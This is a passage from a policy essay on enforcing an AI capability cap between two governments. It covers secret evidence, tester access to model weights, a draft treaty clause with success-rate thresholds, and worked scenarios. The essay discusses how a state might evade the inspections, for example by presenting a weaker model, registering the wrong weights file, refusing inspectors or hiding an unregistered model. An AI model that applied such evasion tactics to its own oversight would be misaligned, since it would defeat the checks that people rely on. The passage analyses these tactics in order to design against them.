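| the other party may depart from the cap | 1 | 1 | 50% | 30 |

The steps are so close together that chance alone can move a model from one to the next, since it typically shifts a result of this kind by four or five successes. The figures also leave out the elicitation gap, so if anything they understate the probability of a crossing.

### Secret evidence and access to the model

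In June 2026 Anthropic could not properly answer the charge against Fable until it had seen the Amazon report. Evidence can be shown to the accused without being published. But some evidence is hard to share even with the accused, because a government may have learned about a rival's model from a spy, or because the evidence includes a working attack or a laboratory protocol that can do harm no matter who has it.

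A workable rule would be that secret evidence can justify a test but never a determination that a crossing has occurred. The test-ban treaty comes close. A state can support its request for an inspection with lawfully obtained data from its own satellites and sensors, but the inspectors then collect evidence on the ground. If the council finds that a request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the inspection and suspend its right to request another. An AI treaty could copy both provisions. A government that acted on a false tip from its intelligence agency would then lose some money and credibility, and the accused state would lose a few weeks.

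For dangerous material, experts from both governments could examine the full record in a secure room and sign a public report that gives the score, the number of attempts and any dissent, but not the method. Some national courts similarly let lawyers with security clearance see evidence that their clients may not. This is not entirely fair, because the accused can't respond to details they haven't been told. It would work better in the treaty example, because the accused government's own experts would see the full record.

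The testers also need more access to the model than a chat window gives them. Auditors distinguish between black-box access, which lets a tester send questions and read answers like any customer, and white-box access, which can include the weights, the model's internal signals and the ability to train it further. A panel that wants to switch off the safeguards and train the model a little further needs something close to white-box access. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get this only for models from its own country, so they expect institutes will have to recognise one another's results. That seems feasible between allies, but the United States and China would probably want to observe each other's tests.

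A rival's experts could test the model without receiving its weights. The developer's staff would run it on the developer's machines, in a room with no outside connection. The experts would bring the tasks, choose their order and watch every attempt, then leave with a record of the scores. The panel would have to retire the tasks afterwards.

A dishonest state could present a weaker model for such a test. To make this harder, the developer could deposit a cryptographic hash of the weights when it registers the training run's result. Inspectors could then check that the tested file matches. They could also send the same questions to the public service and compare the answers. Neither check helps if the developer registered the wrong file and keeps the real model for its government's private use.

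### A draft clause

The following clause combines these ideas for the two governments in the example. It assumes that an annex sets out the test protocol, the required access and a way to replace tasks that are no longer useful.

> 1. The panel shall test each registered model in 100 attempts under the annexed protocol, without safeguards.
>
> 2. If the model succeeds at least 23 times, the parties shall meet within 14 days.
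>
> 3. If the model succeeds at least 26 times, the party in whose jurisdiction its developer works shall suspend the model's training, release and transfer until the retest, for no more than 60 days.
>
> 4. Within 45 days of a result under paragraph 3, a joint team shall make 100 new attempts. Each party shall appoint half the team, and a third state agreed in advance shall appoint its chair. If at least 30 attempts succeed, the chair shall declare a crossing. The suspension shall then continue, and the other party may depart from the cap to the extent and for the time necessary to protect its security.
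>
> 5. If a party refuses the access listed in the annex, or delays the retest past its deadline, the model shall count as having crossed the threshold. A party gains no rights from its own refusal.
>
> 6. The parties may set aside any of these effects by agreement.

A party can dispute the first result through the retest, which uses tasks the model has not seen. The chair can exclude an attempt if a task or scoring script was faulty, but must publish the reason. Arguments about whether the test measured danger well belong at the meeting, where the parties can change the protocol for future models but not for the one tested.

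In a clear crossing, a model succeeds in 62 of the first 100 attempts and 58 in the retest. The parties meet within two weeks, by which time training has already stopped, and the chair declares a crossing by day 45. The clause should work reliably for strong models. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would lead to a declaration about 98 per cent of the time. One with a true rate of 20 per cent would lead to a meeting about a quarter of the time, a suspension about 9 per cent of the time, and a false declaration about once in a thousand cases.

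Nobody can force the developer's government to obey, and the remedy may add to the danger, because if the other party trains its own system above the cap, there will be two powerful models instead of one. The words "necessary to protect its security" are also vague, as they were in the naval treaty of 1936. If a spy copied the weights before the first test, the suspension doesn't affect the copy. Without the ban on release, a model could be released before its retest is finished. Astra was released 27 days after its first warning, and the clause allows 45 days for the retest.

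**An ambiguous score.** Another model succeeds 27 times in the first test, so its training stops, but only 24 times in the retest. The chair declares no crossing, and training resumes. The rival government complains that 27 was enough to stop the training and that nothing has changed since. Across both tests, the model succeeded in 51 of 200 attempts, so there is about a 9 per cent chance that its true rate is 30 per cent or more. By the table's standards, that chance justifies the meeting but not a longer suspension, so the clause gives the right result.

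A model whose true rate is exactly 30 per cent has by definition crossed the threshold, but the clause would trigger a declaration only about 45 per cent of the time. The developer can also train the model a little further after the retest and argue that the result no longer applies. The annex would have to specify how much additional training makes a new model, and the panel would have to test each new model from the beginning, perhaps several times a year.

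Suppose a government refuses a test by saying that the model belongs to its armed forces and turning the joint team away. The model is then presumed to have crossed the threshold, so the government must suspend its training, and its rival may depart from the cap. The rival doesn't need proof, which Britain and the United States lacked in 1938. But a government that refuses inspectors may well ignore the duty to suspend too, in which case the presumption lets the rival depart from the cap but doesn't stop the model's training.

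A government might even want that outcome. If it wants to end the treaty without being the first to leave, it can refuse a test, wait for its rival to abandon the cap, and blame the rival for the race that follows. An accuser could also try to provoke a refusal by demanding access that no state would grant, such as a copy of the weights. The annex's closed list of required access guards against such demands, as long as the parties keep the list realistic.

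The clause fails completely for an unregistered model, because there is no first test, no score and no request for the other party to refuse. A government would need other evidence that the model existed, such as a data centre's electricity use, a chip shipment or an employee willing to talk. The parties would have to let such evidence start a test as well, and the accused government would have to let inspectors into a building where it has declared no such model.
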